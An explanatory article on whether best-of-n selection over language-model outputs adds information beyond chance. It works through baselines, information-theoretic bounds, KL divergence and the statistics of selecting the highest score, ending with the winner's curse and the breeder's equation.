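# Whether Selecting the Best of Many Sampled Outputs Adds Information Beyond Chance

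## Best-of-n selection and what it would mean to beat chance

Best-of-n selection is a way of getting a better output from a random process without changing the process. A user draws n outputs, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. Today it is mainly used with language models, programs that have learned from large bodies of text to answer a prompt and that usually answer differently each time they run. The kept output will tend to score higher than a single draw because it is the maximum of several. A higher score does not guarantee a better output, and whether any improvement is more than luck depends largely on what "luck" means.

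### The parts of a best-of-n run

The generator is whatever produces the outputs, which could be a language model, a pair of dice or a monkey at a typewriter. For a language model, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the generator as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The n outputs drawn for one prompt form the candidate pool. The evaluator assigns each candidate a score. The target is what the user wants from the output, such as a correct answer, and is distinct from the score.

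Suppose the prompt asks how many positive divisors 360 has, and n is 4. The generator produces the answers 24, 18, 24 and 12. The evaluator is a reward model, a second program trained to predict how good a response is, and it scores the answers 0.71, 0.83, 0.64 and 0.20, in that order. Best-of-n keeps 18 because it has the highest score, but the correct answer is 24. The procedure worked as designed given those scores, yet the user got a wrong answer even though half the answers in the pool were right. An evaluator that factorised 360 and counted the divisors would have kept a 24.

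*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the method as n independent draws from the same distribution, so the tenth draw is no better on average than the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a random search for a high-scoring output, in which the reward model only reranks what the generator has already produced.

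The evaluator can be a reward model that approximates human preferences or correctness, a test suite that runs candidate programs, a proof checker that verifies formal proofs step by step, a person who reads the candidates, or the generator grading its own output. All of these count as best-of-n, so a general claim about best-of-n tends to be hard to assess without knowing which evaluator was used.

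### The sceptic's worry

A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any given text, including all of Shakespeare, but nobody concludes from this that the monkey can write. Sceptics about best-of-n apply the same reasoning. They argue that something good will turn up by luck given enough draws, so crediting the generator or the method after picking it out mistakes the result of many attempts for ability.

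Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) named *Large Language Monkeys* after this theorem, and they concede that any model that gives every possible sequence a non-zero probability will, with unlimited samples, produce a correct answer to every problem. Coverage, also called pass@n or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object to using coverage at large sample sizes to measure reasoning because it "confounds true capability with random chance".

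The objection is strongest when there are few possible answers. Ten blind guesses among four options will include the right one about 94% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues use a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 distinct values, and a blind guesser who knew those values would solve about 97% of such problems with 100 guesses each. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage measurements. Open-ended answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a very large number of attempts also gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct result by accident.

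The monkey story leaves out the reader, who has to find the sonnet among an astronomical quantity of gibberish. Brown and colleagues separate coverage from precision, the ability to identify the correct samples in a collection. Drawing more samples increases coverage, but precision has to come from the evaluator.

### Ten draws at ten per cent

These two things differ greatly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a generator answers a certain problem correctly 10% of the time, and we draw ten candidates from it.

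Each candidate is wrong with probability 0.9. All ten are wrong with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the pool contains at least one right answer about 65% of the time. An oracle pick, the choice of an evaluator that always recognises the best candidate in the pool, is therefore right about 65% of the time. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states that, in general, coverage (the probability that the pool contains a right answer) equals the success rate of best-of-n with a perfect verifier.

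Choosing a candidate at random, instead of using the oracle, gives a right answer 10% of the time, because the pool of ten holds one right answer on average. This random-pick baseline equals the success rate of a single draw for any n.

| Draws | Random pick is right | Pool contains a right answer, so the oracle pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
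| 50 | 10% | 99.5% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figure for 50 draws as an illustration of best-of-n with a perfect reward model. The whole rise in the right-hand column is available only to an evaluator that can tell right from wrong. Even among pools of ten that contain a right answer, a random pick finds it just 15% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.65).

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the evaluator determines how often the user gets a right answer. In this example, most real evaluators would pick one between 10% and 65% of the time, depending on how often they accept wrong answers or reject right ones. An evaluator can also do worse than 10%. If it always scored wrong answers above right ones, it would pick a right answer only when all ten candidates were right, which happens in about one in ten billion pools. Drawing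 more candidates makes this kind of evaluator do worse, because the pool is more likely to include a wrong answer.

The example concerns one problem. Across many problems, average accuracy doesn't show how much selection can help, because selection can only exploit differences among candidates for the same problem. Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models that are both right half the time. Model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the other half. With ten draws per problem and an oracle, model A solves 99.9% of problems and model B still solves 50%. Model B's candidates for any given problem are either all right or all wrong, so no evaluator can improve its score.

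### Three meanings of "beyond chance"

For best-of-n, beating chance could mean passing any of three comparisons, and a system can pass one and fail another.

**Against a random pick from the same pool.** This comparison keeps the generator and the candidates fixed and changes only the way of choosing. If the kept output is better on average than a candidate chosen uniformly at random from the same pool, the evaluator has contributed something. In the example above, an evaluator that picks a right answer 40% of the time does 30 percentage points better than the blindfolded chooser. Comparing pools of different sizes is not a substitute for this test, and neither is the coverage figure, which describes what is in the pool but not how well the evaluator chooses from it.

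**Against a blind source with the same selector.** This comparison addresses the monkey argument by keeping the selector fixed and replacing the generator with a source that has no information about the problem. Suppose again that the generator covers 65% of problems in ten draws. Whether that beats chance depends on the size of the answer space. If each problem has a thousand equally plausible numerical answers, a blind source includes a right answer in its pool of ten only 1% of the time, so the generator does far better than chance. If the problems are multiple choice with four options, the blind source includes a right answer 94% of the time, so the generator does worse than guessing.

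In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon generated random text from 26 letters and a space, first with all 27 symbols equally likely and then with more and more of the statistics of English built in. The first source produces gibberish, and its chance of typing a given five-letter word in five keystrokes is about one in 14 million. Once each letter depends on the two before it, the output is still random but contains near-words like "GROCID" and a few real ones like "WHEY". A reader who kept the most English-looking line out of ten would do much better with this second source. The reader's taste is the same in both cases, so the difference would come from the source.

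If 1,024 people each try to call ten coin flips, on average one of them will call all ten correctly. Selecting that person for their perfect score is best-of-n with n equal to 1,024. The calls did match the flips, but only by luck, so if the same person calls ten new flips, the expected score is five.

A fresh evaluation removes luck in the scoring but not luck in the sampling. If one of ten attempts at a sum is correct by accident, it is still correct when somebody checks it the next day. This is useful if the aim is a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the generator is any good. The second evaluation also needs a different basis, such as new tests or a judge who has not seen the first scores, because running the same reward model again on the same text will usually reproduce the same mistake.

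A system can easily pass some of these comparisons and fail others. If a perfect proofreader selects from a monkey's random typing, the selected pages beat a random pick from the same pages and hold up on rereading, but the monkey can't do better than a blind source because it is one. An excellent generator whose outputs are selected by coin toss comfortably beats a blind source, but the selection contributes nothing.

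### Measuring information

Measuring how much information selection adds requires a unit. Shannon treated a message as something selected from a set of possible messages and measured information by the logarithm of the set's size. His unit is the bit, which is the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss, or in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning the suit of a card from a well-shuffled deck provides two bits, because there are four equally likely suits and two halvings leave one. Some authors use natural logarithms and count in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

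Less likely outcomes carry more information. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, defines the information in an event of probability p as log2(1/p) bits. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, learning that a particular candidate is right provides 3.3 bits, while learning that it is wrong provides only 0.15 bits. Entropy is the average of these values, weighted by each outcome's probability. Here it is 0.47 bits per candidate, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

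Entropy measures uncertainty about one thing, and mutual information measures how much learning something else reduces that uncertainty. If a friend looks at a card and reports its colour, uncertainty about the suit falls from two bits to one, so the colour and the suit share one bit of mutual information. If the friend instead tosses a coin without looking at the card and announces "red" or "black" accordingly, the announcement still has one bit of entropy, but its mutual information with the suit is zero. A friend who looks but misreports the colour one time in ten conveys about 0.53 bits.

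A signal can vary without being informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies this distinction to people who label which of two responses is better. An even split of labels may mean that the responses are about equally good or that the labellers were not paying attention, and the entropy of the labels does not distinguish these cases. The same problem arises with an evaluator in best-of-n. Its scores may vary widely between candidates, but they are useful only to the extent that they reveal which candidates meet the target. For a choice among ten candidates, the evaluator can convey at most log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, and an evaluator that tosses a coin conveys none.

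In best-of-n selection, the uncertainty that matters belongs to a user who has ten conflicting answers to a mathematical problem and cannot work out which is right. A checker that does the working gives that user real information. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, however, that when a question has a unique answer, the question already determines it, so in Shannon's sense no uncertainty remains for any evaluator to remove. This is strictly correct for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who would learn nothing from the checker.

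The last measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far selection has shifted the distribution of outputs. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the generator is a fair coin and the evaluator scores heads above tails. With one draw, heads comes up half the time and the divergence is zero. With two draws, the kept result is tails only if both were tails, so it is heads three times in four and the divergence is 0.19 bits. With ten draws, the kept result is tails once in 1,024 runs and the divergence is 0.99 bits. The divergence can never exceed one bit, which is its value for a coin that always lands heads.

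KL divergence measures how far selection shifts the distribution of outputs, but not whether the shift is an improvement. If the user wanted tails, the evaluator that favours heads would produce exactly the same figures while making the output steadily worse. In the ten-draw example, the oracle pick raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 65%, a divergence of about 1.3 bits if outputs are classed only as right or wrong. A random pick leaves the chance at 10%, so the divergence is zero.

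## Mathematical limits on the information a selection can carry

Some limits on best-of-n follow from counting and hold for every evaluator, whether it is a proof checker or a coin flip. They cap how much information a choice can carry, how much of that information can be about the target, and how far choosing can shift the output.

### A choice among N candidates carries at most log2 N bits

An evaluator's choice among eight candidates reveals at most three bits of information about anything, including the evaluator's own standards. It reaches three bits when all eight choices are equally likely. Mao and colleagues prove the general version in a paper on training models with random rewards. Their candidates are finished training runs, and they wanted to know how much information about right answers could leak in when a researcher keeps the best run.

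Let C be the pool of N candidates, K the number of the chosen one and C_K the chosen candidate itself. Let V be the evaluator, which the observer does not know in advance and therefore treats as random. Then

I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log2 N,

where I is mutual information, H is entropy, and the bar means that the observer already has the pool. Each inequality has a short justification:

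- Given the pool, the number K fixes the chosen text, so the text cannot reveal more about the evaluator than the number does.
- The information in K about the evaluator equals the entropy of K minus whatever entropy remains once the evaluator is known. It therefore cannot exceed the entropy of K.
- A quantity with N possible values has entropy of at most log2 N, and reaches it only when all N values are equally likely.

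In practice, choices often carry less information than the bound allows. In the earlier pool of 24, 18, 24 and 12, two candidates are identical, so the kept text can take only three values and reveals at most 1.58 bits instead of 2. If an evaluator picks uniformly at random, the entropy of K reaches log2 N, but the choice reveals nothing.

The bound of log2 N bits applies only to the choice of one candidate from N. A full ranking of eight candidates can convey up to 15.3 bits about the evaluator, because there are 40,320 possible orders, and exact scores can convey more. The bound also limits everything the kept output reveals about the evaluator only if the candidates are fixed independently of it. If a developer trained the generator against the same reward model later used for selection, the candidates already contain information about that reward model. Repeated selection can add up to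 log2 N bits in each round.

### One bit can be worth a great deal or nothing

A three-bit limit on the information in a selection does not limit how much the selection can improve the result. Suppose a pool holds two programs, one that sorts any list correctly and one that crashes on launch. A random pick works half the time, and one bit identifying the working program raises that to 100%. If the working program is worth a million pounds and the other is worth nothing, that bit raises the expected value of the pick by half a million pounds. Conversely, ten bits can single out one poem from 1,024, but the user gains nothing if the poems are equally good.

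Information limits how much selection can improve quality when quality has a fixed scale. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove such a limit for selection when an evaluator can check only parts of an answer. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the evidence provides I nats of information about the candidates' quality beyond what the selector already had, the expected quality of the single kept candidate rises by at most the square root of I/2.

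One bit is 0.69 nats, so it permits a gain of at most 0.59. The two programs achieve 0.5. A hundredth of a bit still permits a gain of about 0.06, because the limit is proportional to the square root of the information. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, an oracle pick that raises accuracy from 10% to 65% with ten draws requires at least 0.88 bits of information about which candidates are right. A choice among ten can carry up to 3.3 bits, which is more than enough, but the evaluator may not have the information needed.

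### The evidence behind a choice sets its ceiling

A choice can be informative about the target only if the evidence behind it is. Let T record which candidates are right, let E be everything available to the evaluator, and let K again be the choice. E includes the prompt, the candidates, the results of any tests, and whatever a reward model retains from its training. If the evaluator has no other route to the truth, then K depends on T only through E, and the data-processing inequality gives

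I(T; K) ≤ I(T; E).

The proof counts the information that E and K jointly hold about T in two ways. Counting E first gives I(T; E), and K adds nothing to this because it was computed from E and perhaps some coin tosses. Counting K first gives I(T; K), to which E may add something. The two totals are equal, so I(T; K) cannot exceed I(T; E).

If an evaluator checks only whether a program compiles, it gives the same result for a correct program and an incorrect one that both compile. No further analysis of that result can choose between them better than guessing. Improving the choice requires running the programs.

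*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author theory paper, applies the same inequality to chains of accept-or-reject checks. Its central formula is Bayes' rule in odds form. If an evaluator accepts a share β of right candidates and a share α of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by β/α. In the paper's worked example, the generator is right 55% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by four, and an accepted answer is right 83% of the time. An answer that passes five such checks is right 99.92% of the time.

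The five checks achieve this only if their errors are independent among correct candidates and among wrong ones. Applying the same rule to the same evidence five times would give the same verdict each time, and the answer would still be correct 83% of the time. By Aksu's theorem, no chain of checks that all work from the same evidence can be more reliable than the best single decision based on that evidence. Independent checks also require the generator to produce more candidates, since a correct one passes all five only about a third of the time.

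In this example, a single verdict carries 0.28 bits about whether a candidate is right, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.99 bits. This modest amount is enough to cut the error rate among accepted answers from 45% to 17%.

### How far selection shifts the output

When no scores are tied, the KL divergence between the generator's output distribution and the best-of-n distribution has a simple formula, which follows from the ranks of the outputs.

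An output's rank u is the share of single draws that score below it, so an output with u = 0.9 beats 90% of draws. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The density of the best draw's rank is the derivative of u^n, which is n·u^(n−1).

Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1). With four draws, outputs at the very top become four times as likely and the median output becomes half as likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept outputs:

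KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du, where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n nats.

Choosing the best of n samples multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so the selected output's distribution diverges from the original by at most log2 n bits. The divergence is below this limit because only an output at the top of the scoring range gets the full factor of n, and the winner is usually near the top rather than at it. As n grows, the shortfall approaches one nat, or about 1.44 bits.

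Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though researchers had quoted it for several years as the exact value. They represent each possible text as an interval of ranks from a to b, whose length b − a is the text's original probability. Best-of-n returns that text with probability b^n − a^n. The formula also counts the shift in probability from the lower end of each interval to the upper end, which doesn't affect the output because every point in the interval is the same text. Removing this shift can only lower the divergence, and summing over all the intervals gives the bound.

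Ties, like repeats, can make the divergence much smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose the evaluator is a perfect pass-or-fail check that breaks ties at random, and 10% of the generator's outputs pass. Selection makes passing outputs more common but does not favour one passing output over another. No output becomes more than ten times as likely, so the divergence can never exceed log2(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits.

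| Draws (n) | log2 n | KL formula, in bits | Actual KL with a pass-or-fail score that 10% of outputs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 2.04 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 3.32 |

The size of the error depends on how likely the pool is to contain repeats. If every output has a different score and no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. The error is negligible for long answers. With 100 draws and no exact text more likely than one in a billion, it is below 0.00002 nats. It can matter for short answers. When the researchers asked a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France and scored each response by its likelihood, the formula was already noticeably too high at about 20 draws. For a generator that picks evenly among L possible outputs,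 the true divergence levels off at around L draws, while the formula's value keeps growing.

This correction makes best-of-n look better than earlier work suggested. Researchers often compare ways of steering a model by plotting the gain in score against the KL divergence, because they expect a small divergence to preserve the model's other abilities. Beirami and colleagues point out that curves drawn with the old formula overstate the divergence of best-of-n.

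### Distance without direction

The formula depends only on n, not on the evaluator's quality, so a worthless evaluator can produce the same divergence as an excellent one.

A hash function turns a text into a number by a fixed scrambling rule. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one comma gives an unrelated one. Suppose we draw 16 long solutions to a mathematical problem and keep the one with the highest hash. Solutions with high hashes become up to 16 times as likely as before, solutions with low hashes almost disappear, and the divergence is the full 2.65 bits. But right and wrong solutions have high hashes equally often, so if 10% of the generator's solutions are right, about 10% of the kept ones will be too.

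A particular hash could, by accident, slightly favour right or wrong solutions. Averaged over the possible hashes, the gain is zero as long as the pool contains no repeated texts. Repeats make a hash worse than a random pick when the most common answer is right. In the pool of 24, 18, 24 and 12, a random pick gives 24 half the time. A hash gives both copies of 24 the same number, so on average it selects 24 only a third of the time.

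If the evaluator gives each candidate a fresh random number instead of a hash and keeps the highest, the same text can win in one run and lose in the next. This is a uniform random pick, so the kept output has exactly the generator's original distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks higher-scoring candidates with higher probability instead of always keeping the top one. As the pick becomes more random, the method approaches this same uniform choice among the n candidates, and its output distribution approaches the original.

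The following table compares four evaluators on pools of 16 long solutions, each of which is right with probability 10%.

| Score | KL divergence, in bits | Kept solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random number for each candidate | 0 | 10% |
| Fixed hash of the text | 2.65 | about 10% |
| Perfect pass-or-fail check | 2.04 | 81% |
| The same check with its verdicts reversed | 0.15 | practically none |

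The hash moves the distribution further than the perfect check does, but has no benefit. The reversed check does the most damage but barely moves the distribution, because 90% of the solutions were already wrong.

Win rate, a common measure of success, has the same limitation. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n output beats a fresh single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the same score is used to select the output and to judge the winner. Without ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw wins once in n + 1 times. For n = 16, the best-of-n output therefore wins 94% of the time. Selecting by the hash also gives a 94% win rate if the hash is the judge. A high win rate is evidence of improvement only when the judge has some independent connection to the target.

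### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed a related measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline for how common each would be without optimization. The measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of baseline outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If that share is 1/1,024, the measure is ten bits.

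With the generator as the baseline and the evaluator's score as the ordering, optimization power depends only on where the kept output ranks among the generator's possible outputs. If there are no ties, best-of-n averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats over many runs, which is 4.88 bits for 16 draws and 10.83 for 1,024. These figures exceed the KL divergence partly because even a single unselected draw averages 1.44 bits, since every draw has some rank and a few rank near the top by chance.

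The two measures agree more closely when a procedure keeps drawing until an output reaches a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues calculate that the divergence is then exactly log(1/w), where w is the share of the generator's outputs that qualify. A threshold at the top 1/1,024 therefore gives a divergence of ten bits, which is also the optimization power of an output that only just qualifies. Reaching this threshold takes 1,024 draws on average.

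Yudkowsky's measure adds an explicit ordering of outcomes, and the result can change completely with the ordering used. Choosing the text with the highest hash from 1,024 achieves 10.83 bits on average if the texts are ordered by hash. If they are ordered by quality, the same choice achieves 1.44 bits on average, no more than a single draw. Learning anything about the target from this measure therefore requires ranking outcomes by the target rather than by the evaluator's score.

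### If the question already determines the answer

Mao and colleagues point out that a problem X with a unique answer Y already determines that answer, so H(Y | X) = 0. This is an objection to this way of counting information, because in Shannon's terms a perfect checker and a coin toss both add zero bits.

The objection also shows a limit of the data-processing inequality. A fully specified problem determines which candidates are right, and the evaluator's evidence includes the problem. The upper bound set by the inequality is then as high as it could be, even for an evaluator that cannot add. The inequality is much more restrictive when the target depends on facts missing from the evidence, such as a particular reader's taste or the result of a blood test that nobody ordered.

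Shannon's measure ignores the computation needed to work out an answer, but real users cannot ignore it. Mao and colleagues address this with V-information, also called usable information, which comes from *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2019). Here V stands for a family of predictors, such as all those a given user could run, not for the evaluator.

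For a given family of predictors, the usable information in X about Y is the average surprisal of the best predictor without X minus that of the best predictor with X. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gives to the true value of Y, so the result is in bits. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Let Y be 1 if a random string of 20 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string determines Y, so it contains one full bit of Shannon information about it. For the family of predictors that read only one position, the usable information is zero, because whichever digit they read, the other 19 are equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of ones. A program can go through the string and write down after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd. The last entry in this new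 string is Y, so a predictor that reads one position can now get the whole bit.

The program used only the original string, so the Shannon information about Y stayed the same, but the usable information rose from zero to one bit. Mutual information cannot rise this way, because the data-processing inequality rules out any gain from processing. Mao and colleagues use this distinction to explain how training can improve a model without supplying new facts about the answers, by making information that was already available easier to extract.

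The same argument applies to selection. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on takes 24 divisions, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If a user has ten proposed factorisations, exactly one of them right, and cannot do arithmetic, each has a one-in-ten chance as far as the user can tell. A checker that multiplies out the proposals and identifies the right one removes 3.3 bits of the user's uncertainty.

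This answers the objection, but it makes the amount of usable information an evaluator provides depend on who receives it. The same checker gives 3.3 bits to the user who cannot do arithmetic and none to one who has already multiplied out all ten proposals. Anyone who claims that selection added a certain number of usable bits therefore has to specify what the recipient could have worked out alone.

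### Six questions or sixty

The log2 N bound limits how much information a choice can carry, but the work needed to obtain that information can vary enormously with the kind of question the evaluator can ask.

Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the difference is as large as possible. Suppose a medical report makes six yes-or-no claims about a scan, such as whether there is a fracture and whether it is on the left. There are 2^6, or 64, possible combinations of answers. The pool contains one report for each combination, and exactly one report is right on all six claims. At the start, each report is equally likely to be the correct one.

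An evaluator that can check individual claims can find the right report among 64 with six yes-or-no questions. If there is a fracture, the evaluator can discard the 32 reports of no fracture. The next answer eliminates 16 more, and after six answers one report remains. Fewer yes-or-no questions can't guarantee finding the right report, because each answer provides at most one bit and the choice requires six. In general, this method takes log2 K questions for K candidates.

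Now suppose the evaluator can only check whether a complete report is right. The answer is nearly always no, which eliminates only one candidate. With 64 reports, the first check provides only 0.12 bits on average, compared with a full bit for a question about one claim. After q checks, the evaluator has found the right report with probability q/K. If it has not, it can guess among the remaining K − q reports, which raises the total probability of success to (q + 1)/K. Exceeding 95% with 64 reports takes 60 checks, and the number needed for any given success rate grows in proportion to K.

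Both evaluators are infallible and choose from the same pool. The one that checks claims is faster because each answer gives information about every candidate. The construction depends on this overlap, and Zhang and colleagues do not say that real pools have as much of it. If the leading candidates all agree on a claim, checking it will not help to choose among them.

The advantage also shrinks when some checks are wrong. Suppose a smaller version has four claims and 16 reports, and each check is right 90% of the time. The evaluator picks the right report when all four checks are right, which happens 66% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The four answers provide 2.1 of the four bits needed for certainty. If each check is right only half the time, the answers provide no information and the evaluator does no better than a random pick.

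### From theorems to real evaluators

Aksu's formula requires the shares of right and wrong candidates that the evaluator accepts, and multiplying the odds across several checks also requires their errors to be independent. Two language models trained on similar text may well accept the same wrong answers, and no theorem can determine how often. The log2 N bound requires neither acceptance rates nor independent errors, so it assigns the same four bits of capacity to a proof checker, a reward model and a hash when each chooses among 16 candidates. Measuring how much of that capacity an evaluator uses requires candidates whose quality is known from another source.

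Zhang and colleagues tested their method on four sets of questions about medical images. They used 16 candidate answers per question, and a larger model from the same family as the generator did most of the checking. Their method outperformed choosing the most common answer by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero for two of the four sets.

Their estimates of how well each kind of check separated right from wrong candidates help explain the small gains. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation, the model's checks of individual claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and its judgments of complete answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. So the claim checks, though far more efficient than complete-answer judgments in the construction, were close to uninformative in practice and carried less of the signal. The researchers fitted these estimates on the same data they used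 to compare the methods, so the estimates are a diagnosis, not an independent test. They did not estimate the information ceiling for any of the four sets.

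## The statistics of picking the highest score

Limits on information set a maximum on what selection can achieve, but they don't predict how much a particular evaluator will achieve. If quality and scores follow normal distributions (bell curves), we can predict that from just the number of candidates, how much they differ in quality, and how closely their scores track their quality.

### How high the best of n stands

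If we sort n random draws by size, the value at each position, including the maximum, is called an order statistic. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for the average value at each position when the draws come from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of normal draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

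The integral for the maximum follows from the earlier formula for the rank of the best draw, with u replaced by Φ(x), the probability that one draw falls below x. The mean of the maximum is

M_n = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral covers all values of x. A computer can evaluate this easily. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the average gap between the highest and lowest draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, half of this gap is the expected maximum, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For a thousand draws it is about 3.24, according to an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

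When scores are normally distributed, each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the expected highest score by less than the one before. Going from one draw to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, from ten to a hundred adds 0.97, and from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.73. A rule of thumb from the blogger tsvibt, in *The power of selection*, helps explain this. The best of n draws is roughly a one-in-n event, and the bell curve thins so quickly that an event ten times rarer lies only a little further out.

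For large n, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives this as an upper bound that the true value approaches as n grows. The gap closes slowly, from a bound of 3.03 and a true value of 2.51 at n = 100 to a bound of 5.26 and a true value of about 4.87 at n = 1,000,000.

Any procedure that shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats, so it can raise the average by at most 2.69 standard deviations. The expected maximum of 100 samples is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to that limit.

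### From score to quality

These figures describe the score, but the user cares about quality. The correlation ρ between the two is 1 if scores rise in exact proportion to quality, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if higher scores tend to go with worse outputs.

Suppose quality and score are jointly normal, quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a candidate's score is z standard deviations above the average score. The average quality of candidates with that score is then μ + ρσz. In best-of-n, the winner's z averages M_n. The scores alone determine the winner, so winning reveals nothing about a candidate's quality beyond what its score already reveals. Therefore

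true gain = ρ × M_n × σ.

tsvibt reaches the same result by asking how far we can push a total when we can select on only one part of it. Suppose the total is the average of many coin flips and we can see half of them. The visible half has a correlation of 0.71 with the total. Choosing the best of 100 sets of flips by their visible halves therefore raises the total by 1.77 standard deviations instead of 2.51.

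Suppose a generator writes essays whose true quality averages 500 points, with a standard deviation of 100, and an evaluator keeps the highest-scoring of 100 essays. The kept essay's quality averages about 750 if the correlation between scores and true quality is 1, about 625 if it is 0.5, and 500, the same as a random pick, if it is 0. In all three cases, the winning score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean score, so a high winning score is not evidence that selection worked.

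| Draws | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain in quality at correlation 1 | At correlation 0.5 | At correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 56 points | 28 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 154 points | 77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 251 points | 125 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 324 points | 162 | 0 |

A better evaluator can replace a very large number of draws. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand draws yield a gain of 162 points, and a perfect evaluator yields about the same gain with 12 draws. If the correlation is negative, extra draws make the kept essay worse. At −0.2, the best-scoring of 100 essays averages 450.

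The gain also depends on whether the evaluator selects whole outputs or parts of them. tsvibt shows that if a total consists of k equal and independent parts, choosing the best of n for each part gains √k times as much as choosing the best of n whole outputs. With 100 four-paragraph essays, combining the best first paragraph, the best second paragraph and so on would raise quality by 5 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for choosing the best whole essay. Fewer than one whole essay in three million would be that good. The calculation assumes that an essay's quality is the sum of its paragraphs' qualities, which is probably not true of an essay stitched together from four others.

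### Why the winning score overstates the winner

Suppose each essay's score is its true quality plus an independent error that averages zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 173 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 200 and a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The winning score among 100 essays then averages about 1,000, but the winner's true quality averages about 625.

No individual score was biased before the selection. But the essay with the highest score is likely to have had a lucky error as well as high quality, and a second reading would not repeat the luck. This is regression to the mean. The share of the winner's lead that is real, on average, is

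h² = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error),

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here h² is 10,000/40,000, or a quarter, so a lead of 500 points in score corresponds to a lead of 125 in quality.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this is the breeder's equation, R = h²S, which livestock breeders have used since the 1930s. S is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed that same average. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are 2 kg heavier than average, and h² for fleece weight is 0.25, the lambs' fleeces will be about 0.5 kg heavier than average. In best-of-n, S is how far the winner's score exceeds the average score, and R is how far its quality exceeds the average quality. The equation gives the same answer as the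 correlation formula because h² is the square of the correlation when errors are independent of quality.

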